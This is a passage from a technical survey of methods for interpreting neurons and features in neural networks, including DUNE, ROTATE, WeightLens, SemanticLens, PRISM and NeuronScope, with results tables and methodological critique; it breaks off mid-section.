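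They used four scores. AutoInterp has a language model write an explanation of a unit from examples, then tests whether the explanation predicts when the unit is active. Simulation tests whether an explanation predicts how strongly the unit is active. Intruder tests whether a judge can spot the one passage that doesn't belong with four that activate the unit. Embedding tests whether a separate text encoder can tell activating passages from others. "Best other" in the table is the highest score of any SAE or transcoder tested.

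| Score | Gemma: original | Gemma: DUNE | Gemma: best other | Qwen: original | Qwen: DUNE | Qwen: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInterp | 62.1 | 75.9 | 80.7 | 64.5 | 74.4 | 78.3 |
| Intruder | 20.3 | 20.8 | 32.3 | 21.6 | 22.6 | 25.9 |
| Embedding | 66.9 | 69.5 | 84.7 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 60.1 |
| Simulation | 1.5 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 7.1 |

The Gemma figures are for layer 16. DUNE had the best Simulation score there, but not in layer 13. Its Intruder scores are close to the 20% expected from guessing among five passages. DUNE clearly improved on the original units in AutoInterp and Simulation, but had no consistent advantage over SAEs.

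The rankings also depend on the activation cut-off. The AutoInterp scores in the table use a cut-off of 1% of a unit's maximum activation. At 25%, DUNE has the highest score in layer 16 of Gemma, 85.5. At 75%, its Intruder score rises to 38.3, still below one SAE's 42.6. Part of these increases may come from testing different subunits, since the cut-off could change which units are tested.

DUNE's subunits add up to the original unit only if weak activations are included. On input A of the worked example, the subunits output 25 and 7, so a reader who ignores everything below half a subunit's maximum would account for 25 of the unit's 32. The subunits are easiest to interpret with a higher cut-off like this one, which can be reasonable if weak activations are mostly noise, but it leaves part of the unit's activation unexplained.

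### The costs of DUNE

Splitting one layer of DINOv2-B/14 took 26 to 30 hours on a single GPU, although Bağcı and colleagues did not optimize the code. The resulting model took about 17% longer to run per batch than the original. DUNE currently works only for linear layers and the simplest convolutions, so it does not cover attention heads.

The subunits are also dense, meaning that most of them are active on most inputs, whereas an SAE feature is usually inactive. Some of these activations are negative. If the third weight in the worked example were −1, subunit 2 would output −1 on input A and subunit 1 would output 17, for a total of 16. To explain the unit's output on one input, a reader may have to consider every subunit, including some that partly cancel others.

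DUNE splits each unit separately, so subunits of different units can represent the same thing. If 50 units in a layer respond to dogs among other things, DUNE may produce 50 dog subunits. A researcher could find such duplicates by looking for subunits with correlated activations, but if they were removed, the remaining subunits would no longer add up to the original units.

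## Interpreting a neuron from its weights alone

PURE, DUNE and the clustering of neuron embeddings all start with inputs that activate a neuron, so they miss any behaviour that the probing dataset doesn't trigger. A neuron's weights don't depend on that dataset, but they are numbers in coordinates with no obvious meaning. Researchers have to translate them into something readable, which in language models is usually tokens.

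### Vocabulary projection

A language model ends by multiplying the residual stream by an output matrix $U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and the model turns the logits into probabilities. Vocabulary projection applies the same matrix to a neuron's weight vector $w$:

$$z = wU.$$

If $w$ is the neuron's output vector, a positive activation promotes the tokens with the highest scores in $z$ and suppresses those with the lowest.

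*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method. It treats a neuron's input weights as a "key" that detects a pattern in the text, and its output vector as a "value" that stores the likely continuation. If so, the value's top token should match the word that follows the passage that most activates the neuron. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, this almost never happened in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random tokens. Projecting the lower layers' values onto the vocabulary assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the final layer, which Geva and colleagues call naive. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) still lists this assumption as the method's main limitation.

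The later paper *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) used a looser test. Graduate students read the top 30 tokens for each output vector and noted any pattern that covered at least four of them. One GPT-2 vector, for example, had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi" among its top tokens. The students matched 55.1% of the tokens to a concept in the Wikipedia model and 37% in GPT-2, compared with 22.7% and 16% for random vectors. Output vectors therefore contain information about related words, but the students also matched tokens from random vectors to concepts about two-fifths as often.

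Geva and colleagues also separate a neuron's effect on a token into the token's score in $z$, which is fixed, and the neuron's activation, which depends on the input. Vocabulary projection gives only the fixed factor, so it indicates which tokens a neuron would promote but not when.

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar et al., 2022) extended the projection to all of a transformer's weights, including a neuron's input weights $w$. The score for token $t$ is $w\cdot U_t$, where $U_t$ is the token's column of $U$. This would be the neuron's pre-activation, without the bias, if its hidden state were $U_t$. Projecting the input weights therefore amounts to testing the neuron on tens of thousands of artificial hidden states, each made from one token. Real hidden states also contain information from earlier tokens and earlier layers.

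$U_t$ is a plausible input in GPT-2, which uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and score output tokens, but less plausible in models that use separate matrices. Dar and colleagues also leave out biases and layer normalization, and they caution that evidence for the vocabulary view doesn't rule out other factors.

### Kurtosis as a sign of a single concept

Projecting a polysemantic neuron gives a mixture of tokens, just as its dataset examples give a mixture of passages. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, propose a method called ROTATE that splits the weight vector into directions with clearer projections. It needs a way to recognize a clear projection without a human reader, and for this it uses kurtosis:

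$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \mathrm{mean}\left[\left(\frac{z_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and high when a few scores are extreme and the rest are close to the average.

Suppose a vector gives some of 100 tokens a score of 1 and the rest 0. The kurtosis is about 95 if one token scores 1, 45 if two do, and 5 if ten do. Kurtosis therefore measures how few tokens a vector affects, which is not quite the same as how few meanings it has. For example, a vector that promotes two unrelated words would have a kurtosis of 45, while one that promotes ten names of drinks would have 5.

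Avrahamy and colleagues tested the measure on "concept vectors", neurons that Hong and colleagues had identified in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. Each promotes the words of one concept, and removing it damages the model's knowledge of that concept. The median concept vector had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo. This is a useful check, but because these neurons already have coherent vocabulary projections, it provides little evidence about neurons that have one function but no distinctive set of words.

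*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) had already used kurtosis, together with skew, to find neurons with specific effects on the output. Skew measures whether the extreme scores are mostly high or mostly low. Neurons with high kurtosis and positive skew promote a coherent set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. Neurons with high kurtosis and negative skew suppress a coherent set, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.

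### How ROTATE finds channels

Starting from a weight vector $w$, ROTATE searches for a vector $v$ that has high kurtosis but still points in a similar direction to $w$. It minimizes

$$L = -\lambda\,\log\bigl(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(vU)\bigr) + \bigl(1-\cos(w,v)\bigr).$$

The first term rewards kurtosis, the second penalizes cosine distance from the original weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The researchers call each resulting vector a vocabulary channel.

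In a hypothetical model with two dimensions and 100 tokens, the token "horse" has the column (1, 0), "invoice" has (0, 1), and the other 98 have (0, 0). A neuron with the output vector (1, 1) gives both words a score of 1, so its kurtosis is about 45. The vector (1, 0) promotes only "horse" and has a kurtosis of 95, but its cosine with the neuron is only 0.71. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the loss is lowest at about (0.94, 0.34), so the channel is a compromise between a pure concept and the neuron's actual weights, with "horse" scoring nearly three times as high as "invoice".

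ROTATE doesn't adjust $v$ directly. It learns a vector $h$ and uses it to reflect $w$:

$$v = wR, \qquad R = I - \frac{2hh^{T}}{\|h\|^2}.$$

This $R$ is a Householder reflection, which mirrors $w$ across the plane perpendicular to $h$. For example, if $h = (1, -1)$, it maps $w = (3, 4)$ to $(4, 3)$, which has the same length.

A single reflection can turn $w$ into any other vector $v$ of the same length, by setting $h = w - v$. Neither term of the loss depends on length, so the search can reach every direction, and only the cosine penalty ties a channel to its neuron. This explains why the method worked no better when Avrahamy and colleagues used two reflections, which together make a rotation.

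Each search gives one channel. To find another, ROTATE masks the tokens that stood out in the last channel by setting their scores to zero, then searches again from the original $w$. In the best setting, it masks tokens more than four standard deviations from the mean. In the example, "horse" is about nine standard deviations above the mean and "invoice" about three, so ROTATE would mask only "horse". Without masking, repeated searches mostly found the same direction, and 20 of them accounted for 19% of the weight vector's length, versus 78% with masking. ROTATE also masks "glitch tokens" from the start, because these tokens rarely appeared in training and have extreme vectors that would otherwise steer the search toward them.

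Avrahamy and colleagues ran 50 searches for each weight vector, so the number of channels does not measure how many behaviours there are. The same is true of the number of subunits in DUNE. Masking can split one broad concept across channels, because each new channel must consist of new words. For example, one neuron in Gemma-2-2B has a channel for "ride", "bike" and "horseback" and another for "donkey", "horse" and "mule".

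ROTATE can split all three weight vectors of a gated neuron into channels, which helps explain the neuron's positive and negative activations. Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B activates positively on technical text about signs and negation, such as a statement that x − y equals x + (−y), and negatively on the phrase "it wasn't until 1817". Its gate vector has a channel for "negative" and another for "until". Its output vector has a channel that promotes "negative" and "positive" when the activation is positive, and others that promote "until", "waiting" and "wasn't" when it is negative.

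### Testing whether channels describe the neuron

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using channels of the gate weights. To measure faithfulness, they had a language model describe each channel and write 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others did.

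The completeness test used passages that strongly activate a neuron, each assigned to the channel that best aligned with the passage's hidden state. A judge model then saw the passage with five descriptions and had to choose the one for the assigned channel. The other four described channels from other neurons. The table gives the range of average scores across the four layers.

| | ROTATE | SAE features | Random baseline |
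|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.46–0.71 | 0.33–0.49 | 0.17–0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.49–0.60 | 0.36–0.49 | 0.20 |

ROTATE scored higher than the SAEs in every layer, though between 29% and 54% of its channels failed the faithfulness test. The SAEs were not designed for this task. They were trained on the residual stream, and the comparison used the 15 features that aligned best with each neuron's weights. Comparing ROTATE with a method that splits neurons, such as DUNE, would be a harder test.

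Finding the channels requires no data, but the scores do depend on data. The language model that described each channel was given its top 50 tokens and up to five passages that strongly activate it, so the scores reflect both weights and examples. One set of SAE features was described in the same way, so the examples don't explain ROTATE's lead over those features. They may still explain part of its absolute score, and scoring descriptions based on tokens alone would show how much.

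The completeness test also does not show whether a neuron's channels differ from each other. The four wrong descriptions come from other neurons, so the judge can succeed by recognizing what the neuron responds to in general. Shabalin and Piotrowski's test was stricter in this respect because both of its options were clusters from the same neuron.

Comparison with a simpler method confirms that the search itself matters. The simpler method takes the top 50 tokens of the neuron's raw projection as the first channel, masks them, takes the next 50 as the second, and so on. With the same description procedure, it scored 0.10 for faithfulness and 0.04 for completeness on 20 Gemma neurons, which is worse than guessing.

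ROTATE's channels contain very different tokens from the raw projection. In another sample of 20 Gemma neurons, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 in the neuron's raw projection. Their median rank in that projection was 122,302 out of 256,000, near the middle. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that ROTATE reveals tokens that direct projection misses. The result may also mean that the neuron's weights as a whole neither favour nor oppose many of these tokens, although a mixture of strongly favoured and strongly opposed tokens could give the same median. The evidence that many channels correspond to something that activates the neuron comes from the faithfulness scores, not from the token lists alone.

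Repeating the search from four random starting points gave similar channels, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between matched pairs. The channels are therefore stable solutions of the loss, but the preference for high kurtosis could still have created them.

### Removing channels

Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from the gate weights. For a channel $v$ scaled to length one, the new weights are

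$$w' = w - (w\cdot v)\,v.$$

The neuron's activation fell to near zero on inputs assigned to that channel but barely changed on inputs assigned to the others. The researchers interpret this as evidence that each channel causes a distinct part of the neuron's behaviour.

Part of this result follows from how they assigned the inputs, and would appear even if the channels' directions meant nothing. For a hidden state $x$, removing $v$ lowers the neuron's weighted sum by $(w\cdot v)(v\cdot x)$. They had assigned each input to the channel with the largest $v\cdot x$, so removing a channel tends to lower the sum most for the inputs in its own group. For example, a neuron with weights (3, 3) has a weighted sum of 6.6 for both of the hidden states (2, 0.2) and (0.2, 2). Removing the direction (1, 0) lowers the sum to 0.6 for the first but only to 6 for the second.

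However, the assignment does not guarantee a large drop. If an input's activation were spread evenly over 50 channels, removing the top one would have little effect. The near-total drop therefore suggests that a single channel accounts for most of the activation on many inputs. A control with random directions equally close to $w$ would show how unusual this is, but Avrahamy and colleagues do not report one.

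For output vectors, they instead inserted the vector into a prompt in place of a token's representation, let the model continue the text, and counted how many of the generated words were among a channel's top 50 tokens. Removing that channel from the vector reduced the share of these words by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel raised it by 14% to 24% on average. Again, some reduction is expected, because removing a direction lowers the scores of the tokens most aligned with it. The researchers also had to scale the vector up, by a factor of 400 in this comparison, to match the length of a token's representation. The test therefore measures what the model can decode from the vector in an artificial setting, and the neuron's effect on ordinary text could differ.

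### Descriptions of whole neurons

The channels can also be combined into a description of the whole neuron. For each of 150 Llama neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model summarize 25 gate channels and 25 channels of the other input vector. They then gave a judge model a passage that activates the neuron, and it chose between this ROTATE description and one written from the neuron's strongest examples. On passages ranked 100 to 500 by activation, the judge chose ROTATE's description 63% to 69% of the time. A weight-based method should help most on these passages, since descriptions based on the strongest examples tend to miss weaker behaviours. On the top 100 passages, ROTATE nearly tied with a description based on both strong examples and the raw vocabulary projection.

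The judge's instructions favored descriptions that cover many themes, because a description was supposed to win if any of its themes explained the passage, with no penalty for the others. In one case, the passage was code that returns a host name. Both descriptions were mainly about sleep, but ROTATE's also mentioned suspension, bursting and code that filters arrays, and it won. A description padded with common themes, such as code and function words, might win some comparisons in the same way. Including one as a control would measure this effect.

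### Behaviours outside the vocabulary

Avrahamy and colleagues chose the layers for their main results because those layers' weights align well with the vocabulary. An appendix reports completeness in other layers. In Llama, it was 0.41 in layer 4 and 0.36 in layer 8, compared with 0.55 in layer 18. In Gemma, it was between 0.37 and 0.44 in layers 2, 8 and 24. These scores are well above the 0.20 expected from guessing, but no better than those of the SAE features in the chosen layers.

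Another limitation listed in the appendix is that ROTATE looks only for features aligned with the vocabulary, which excludes neurons that regulate the model's confidence and those that track position in the text.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how the first kind works. GPT-2's output matrix maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions to almost zero. Some neurons in the last layer have large output vectors that point almost entirely into these dimensions, so they have little direct effect on any token's score and would seem to do almost nothing if judged by their vocabulary projections. But they make the residual stream longer, so the final layer normalization divides everything by a larger number. This shrinks the differences between logits, making the model less confident without changing its top prediction. Stolfo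 and colleagues found such neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

Input weights are limited in similar ways. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes some neurons that depend on a token's position in the text and others that respond to the previous token, for example when that token contains a comma. Projecting a neuron's input weights tests it on the current token alone, so it would show neither pattern.

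### WeightLens

A different way to interpret weights is to follow the connections between units. WeightLens, the companion to CircuitLens, does this for transcoder features. Golimblevskaia and colleagues start from the assumption that a connection is meaningful only if it is much stronger than the others, since most weak connections are noise. They process the layers in order, with three steps for each feature:

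1. Project the vector with which the feature reads the residual stream onto the model's input tokens, and keep the outliers. The cut-off is 4 standard deviations for GPT-2 and 4.5 for Gemma and Llama.
2. Find earlier features whose connection to this one is an outlier, at 3 standard deviations or more. The connection strength is $v_j\cdot u$, the factor in a CircuitLens contribution that stays the same for every input. The feature inherits the earlier features' tokens as candidates.
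3. Run each candidate token through the model on its own, and keep it only if it activates the feature.

The description consists of the remaining tokens in their dictionary forms. It can also include tokens that the feature promotes in the output, but the method cannot validate these.

The second step can find tokens that direct projection misses. A feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "all", but projecting its weights gives "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. Its weights also connect it strongly to a feature in layer 18, whose projection gives "All", "all" and "ALL". The second step assigns these tokens to the layer 20 feature.

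The validation step removes false connections, such as a link between a feature about insects that live on plants and text about frequently asked questions. But it can also remove true ones. A feature in layer 3 responds to Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib, and it has a strong connection to an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted". WeightLens discards both words because neither activates the layer 3 feature on its own. It keeps "receptor", which does activate the feature on its own and appears in many of its strongest examples. The resulting description is correct but doesn't mention the code.

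WeightLens needs no corpus or language model to write descriptions, but it isn't based entirely on weights. Validation requires running the model, and training the transcoder required data.

WeightLens found validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. A feature can count towards these figures even if its description is incomplete, as in the matplotlib case. In Gemma and Llama, the share was lowest in the middle layers, where many features depend on context. Activation-based methods also tended to produce poor descriptions of the features that WeightLens couldn't describe, so some of these features may be hard to interpret by any method.

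The descriptions that WeightLens did produce had higher clarity than activation-based ones but lower purity, which measures whether a feature activates mainly on inputs that fit the description. In layer 21 of Gemma, WeightLens scored 0.71 for clarity, compared with 0.50 and 0.53 for two activation-based methods, and 0.65 for purity, compared with 0.73 and 0.74. The validation step helps explain both results. Every token in a description has already activated the feature, so a language model can easily write text that activates it again. But this step excludes anything that activates the feature only in context, so the description omits some of the inputs that the feature fires on.

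### What the weights leave out

Weights also don't show which inputs occur, which can affect how many behaviours a neuron has. For example, the earlier neuron with weights (3, 3, 0.1) has two behaviours, each driven by a different entry, if the model produces the hidden states (2, 0, 5) and (0, 2, 5). If the first two entries instead always occur together, as in (1, 1, 5), the neuron embedding is (3, 3, 0.5) and there is only one behaviour. The pre-activation is 6.5 in both cases, and ROTATE would find the same channels because the weights are identical. Neuron embeddings distinguish the cases because they include the hidden state.

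Similarly, the output vector doesn't show when a neuron is active. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found that neurons that suppress a set of tokens, such as years, fire far more often when the next token belongs to that set. The paper suggests that they fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and so help to calibrate the prediction. Someone who knew only the weights might expect these neurons to fire where a year would be wrong.

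Vocabulary methods are also less general than neuron embeddings, because they need an output matrix whose columns stand for meaningful items. A language model has tens or hundreds of thousands of such columns, but an image classifier has only one for each class label, and the labels are too few and too broad to name an edge, a texture or a wheel. An image encoder such as DINOv2 has no such columns, because it outputs a vector instead of a label.

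## Interpretations that use labels, other models' embeddings or written descriptions

Vocabulary projection can describe a neuron's behaviour in words, but it is of little use outside language models. Clustering neuron embeddings produces unnamed groups in any kind of model, so someone still has to work out what the members of each group share. Methods that use labelled concepts, a separate embedding model or a language model can do this for far more neurons than a person could.

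Names also make a network searchable. SemanticLens places every neuron of an image classifier in another model's embedding space, so a user can type "bioluminescence" or "watermark" and get the neurons that match best. A search on neuron embeddings has to start from an example, and it only works within one network because separately trained models don't share coordinates. In an external space, researchers can directly compare neurons from different layers, architectures and training runs.

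The drawback of these interpretations is that their words, and sometimes their groups, come from something the studied model doesn't use. Methods differ in how much outside material they use and in how well their makers check the result against the model.

### Labelled concepts

The classic method for naming neurons from labelled concepts is Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017. It uses images in which people have outlined and named objects, parts, materials and colours. For each neuron of a convolutional network, Network Dissection stretches the activation map to the size of the image and keeps only the positions where the activation is in the neuron's top 0.5% over the whole dataset. It then measures how well these positions match each concept's outlines:

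$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels that neuron $k$ picks out in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the set that people labelled with concept $c$. The score, called intersection over union, is 1 if the two sets always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A neuron counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04.

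Suppose a neuron picks out 200 pixels, wheels cover 300, and 100 pixels belong to both. The score for "wheel" is 100/400, or 0.25. If the neuron instead detects all kinds of round shapes, but the dataset has no label for "round", only 20 of its 200 pixels might fall on wheels, for a score of 20/480, or about 0.042. That is just enough to label it a wheel detector, although 90% of its strongest activations are on something else. When a concept is missing from the labels, the neuron gets either no name or the name of something that overlaps with the missing concept.

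To check whether the labels reflected the network, Bau and colleagues rotated a layer's activations so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. The mixtures matched far fewer distinct concepts than the original neurons did. The labels and the scoring were the same, so the difference must come from the network. This is good evidence that the neurons are special directions, but it doesn't show that any particular label is correct.

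Explanations also depend on the choice of dataset. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained the same image models with different labelled datasets and got very different explanations. Explanations of neurons in language models can also change with the dataset, and Shone and Dunlap give this as one reason researchers moved away from neurons.

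### A map of neurons in CLIP's space

Models trained on both images and text can replace much of the laborious work of outlining objects by hand. SemanticLens, presented in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, takes the images that activate a neuron most strongly, typically 30 in its ImageNet experiments. It crops each image to the part responsible for the activation, converts the crops to vectors with a CLIP model, and represents the neuron by the average of these vectors. SemanticLens selects the images and crops using the studied model's own activations and attributions, so CLIP is the only external structure.

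CLIP embeds text and images in the same space, so a word can serve as a search query. SemanticLens ranks neurons for a word by each neuron's cosine similarity to the word minus its similarity to an empty prompt. The subtraction can change the order. For example, a neuron with a similarity of 0.30 to "watermark" and 0.28 to the empty prompt scores 0.02, while one with similarities of 0.27 and 0.20 scores 0.07 and ranks higher.

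SemanticLens labels neurons in the same way, using a list of concepts that the user supplies. If no concept on the list scores better than the empty prompt, the neuron stays unlabelled, which may mean that the list is missing a concept. The researchers looked at unlabelled neurons that mattered for recognizing oxen in a ResNet-50 classifier and found that they responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which often appear in the training photographs of oxen. None of these were on the list, so the researchers only found them by looking at the images.

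The opposite case, a concept that no neuron matches, is harder to interpret. No neuron in the ResNet matched the cattle breeds Angus or Hereford. The researchers take this as a gap in the model's knowledge that more training data might fill, but the model could instead represent a breed through a combination of neurons, none of which matches the breed's name on its own.

To compare two models, SemanticLens finds the most similar neuron in model $N$ for each neuron in model $M$ and averages the similarities:

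$$S_{M\to N} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{u\in M}\max_{v\in N}\cos(u,v).$$

The result depends on the direction of comparison. Suppose $M$ has a dog neuron and a bird neuron, and $N$ has identical ones plus a car neuron whose best match in $M$ has a similarity of 0.4. Then $S_{M\to N}$ is 1, but $S_{N\to M}$ is $(1 + 1 + 0.4)/3 = 0.8$, because $M$ has nothing close to the car neuron.

Comparing individual neurons can be more informative than comparing averages. In a comparison of two ResNet-50 models, the one trained for less time used a single mop-like concept to recognize both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. The model trained for longer had a concept specific to the Komondor.

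Neurons that are close in CLIP's space don't necessarily do the same job. The SemanticLens paper gives the example of stripes on a zebra and on a striped boarfish. CLIP may embed the two similarly, while a classifier that has to tell the animals apart may use them quite differently.

### Testing the map against the model

The SemanticLens researchers tested their findings about oxen by comparing the model's "ox" score on real photographs of oxen with its score on generated images that contained only an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ox photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen generated image. AUC was above 0.98 for each of the three features, so none of them alone was enough to confuse the model. When the generated images contained all three features but no ox, AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the model's top five answers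 for more than half of them.

This test confirms that the model uses these features, but not that it uses them through the neurons SemanticLens identified. An experiment on skin cancer came closer to testing the neurons. The researchers used a CLIP model trained on skin images to label the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer of a melanoma classifier. They then removed 40 neurons whose labels referred to irrelevant features, such as rulers, plasters and red skin.

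Removing these neurons only slightly reduced the model's sensitivity to the irrelevant features. Adding a red tint to images without melanoma still lowered accuracy by more than 20%. Retraining the model on images with artificial versions of these features worked much better. The labels had therefore identified some neurons that carried information about redness, but enough of that information to lower accuracy must still have reached the output through neurons with other labels or none.

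The researchers also compared their scores for how clear, similar and polysemantic neurons look with the judgments of more than 200 people. The correlations were above 0.74, and scores from newer CLIP models generally matched people's judgments better. This supports using CLIP in place of human viewers, but CLIP's scores could match people's judgments of a set of images even if the classifier treats those images differently.

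### PRISM clusters whole passages

SemanticLens gives each neuron one position, so it has to average over a polysemantic neuron's behaviours. PRISM, the method of Kopf and colleagues, gives each language-model neuron five written descriptions. It embeds 1,000 strongly activating web passages, each 512 tokens long, with a separate model and sorts them into five clusters with k-means. Gemini 1.5 Pro then reads the 20 strongest passages in each cluster and writes a short description of what they share. In each passage, brackets mark roughly the tenth of the tokens on which the neuron is most active.

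An earlier automated analysis by OpenAI marked neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's descriptions of the neuron include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles ("a" and "an"). Kopf and colleagues conclude that it responds to several distinct concepts.

PRISM clusters passages by their general meaning, regardless of what the neuron does within them. The neuron determines only which passages are clustered and, afterwards, where the brackets go. A passage therefore has the same vector for every neuron, whereas its neuron embedding would differ between neurons. If one neuron fired on the dates in a set of passages and another fired on the articles in the same passages, PRISM would produce the same five clusters for both, and only the descriptions could distinguish the two neurons.

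PRISM could therefore divide one behaviour by topic. If a neuron fires on the word "a" in both recipes and diaries, the two kinds of text would probably form separate clusters, and a language model might describe one as quantities and the other as personal experiences. The descriptions of neuron 3815 could have arisen this way, since "a" is an indefinite article that also expresses a quantity and is common in personal stories, but the published descriptions aren't enough to tell. Clustering the neuron embeddings at the tokens where the neuron fires would be a useful check, because it would compare what activated the neuron in each passage.

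Ranking passages by average activation also affects which behaviours PRISM can find. A 512-token passage with an activation of 10 on one token and zero on the rest has an average of about 0.02, so it would rank below a passage with an activation of 0.1 on every token. A neuron that responds strongly to a single rare word may therefore be represented mostly by passages in which it is weakly active on many words.

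### How accurate PRISM's descriptions are

Kopf and colleagues test a description by generating texts that fit it and comparing the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary texts. They again use AUC, here the probability that a fitting text activates the neuron more than an ordinary one, so chance is 0.5. The table compares PRISM with GPT-Explain (the descriptions, one per neuron, that OpenAI published in 2023) and with Output-Centric, a method that also considers a unit's effect on the output.

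| | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small SAE features | Gemma SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| GPT-Explain | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| Output-Centric | – | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

PRISM's best description is much better than GPT-Explain's single one, but it is picked from five. Kopf and colleagues measured the effect of this advantage by scoring each GPT-2 XL neuron against descriptions of other neurons. These wrong descriptions scored 0.52 on average, but the best of five scored 0.65, about the same as GPT-Explain's description of the right neuron.

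The real descriptions clearly contain information about the neurons, since they beat the shuffled ones by 0.20 on the best-of-five score and by 0.13 on the average score. But the average PRISM description is no more accurate than one from GPT-Explain, and in Llama its accuracy is close to chance. If a neuron had five behaviours and PRISM had described them all correctly, texts written for each description should activate the neuron, and the average score would also be high.

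In a second control, Kopf and colleagues replaced the strongly activating passages with random ones and assigned them to clusters at random. The best-of-five score fell to 0.68 and the average to 0.54. This shows that the descriptions depend on the passages, but the control changed both the passages and the clusters, so it doesn't isolate the effect of clustering. A better test would divide the strongly activating passages into five random groups. If the resulting descriptions scored as well as the original ones, the benefit would come from asking the language model five times.

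One of the researchers also described the clusters for six cases without seeing PRISM's descriptions. For one polysemantic neuron, both mentioned special occasions and US presidents, but the researcher also mentioned separation and encryption, while PRISM mentioned recollection and personal experiences. For another neuron, the researcher labeled almost every cluster "time measurements", and PRISM mentioned units of time nearly as often. PRISM always makes five clusters, so a reader has to notice when several of them describe the same thing.

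### NeuronScope clusters explanations

NeuronScope, by Liu and colleagues, also gives a neuron several descriptions, but it clusters written statements about the neuron rather than the passages that activate it. GPT-4o writes broad explanations from passages that strongly activate the neuron, then splits these explanations into statements that each give one condition under which the neuron activates. An embedding model converts the statements to vectors, HDBSCAN clusters the vectors, and the statement closest to the centre of each cluster represents that cluster.

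The last stage revises each representative statement up to five times. In each round, GPT-4o generates eight new versions. A simulator, which is a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model trained for the purpose, uses each version to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. The method keeps the version whose predictions correlate best with the real activations.

Liu and colleagues publish the results of every stage for neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o originally explains the neuron in three ways, as responding to words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", to the beginnings of comments and lines of code, and to incomplete or faulty code. The second stage turns these explanations into 16 statements. Clustering reduces them to six, which the last stage makes more specific. The final six describe isolated symbols or oddly placed double curly brackets, the plus signs that mark added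 lines in Git diffs, the "#" before a Python comment, code with errors, unfinished code, and the first character of a comment line.

Calculation is missing from the list, although the first explanation and two of the 16 statements were about it. The clustering may have discarded those statements as isolated points, or another statement may have represented their cluster. Either way, the result depended on distances between sentences and did not take into account how strongly "Calculate" activates the neuron.

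When GPT-4o described the curly brackets, it probably mistook highlighting for part of the code. In Liu and colleagues' examples for another neuron, double curly brackets mark the tokens that activated it, much as square brackets do in PRISM. If GPT-4o did make this mistake, one of this neuron's six supposed behaviours comes entirely from how the researchers presented the text. The description remained after the revision stage, which is meant to correct explanations using the neuron's activations.

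The method can split one behaviour into several, as it does for another neuron in the same layer. In an earlier description, this neuron responds to names of US cities such as Corvallis, Auburn, Rolla and Stillwater, often in connection with a university. NeuronScope gives three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions or events, and towns anywhere in the world. Rolla is an example of the second, and the third covers both, so the descriptions differ in how general they are rather than identifying three separate behaviours.

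Liu and colleagues tested the method on the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. The revision stage raised the average correlation between predicted and real activations in every layer:

| Model | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

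The improvement is consistent, but the revision stage selects versions by the same kind of score that the table reports, so some improvement would be expected from trying up to 40 of them. The baseline is NeuronScope without its last stage. It also splits and clusters the explanations, so the comparison doesn't test whether those steps helped. The only comparison with another method consists of individual examples.

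### From explanations to simulated activations

NeuronScope's simulator follows a procedure that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL in three steps:

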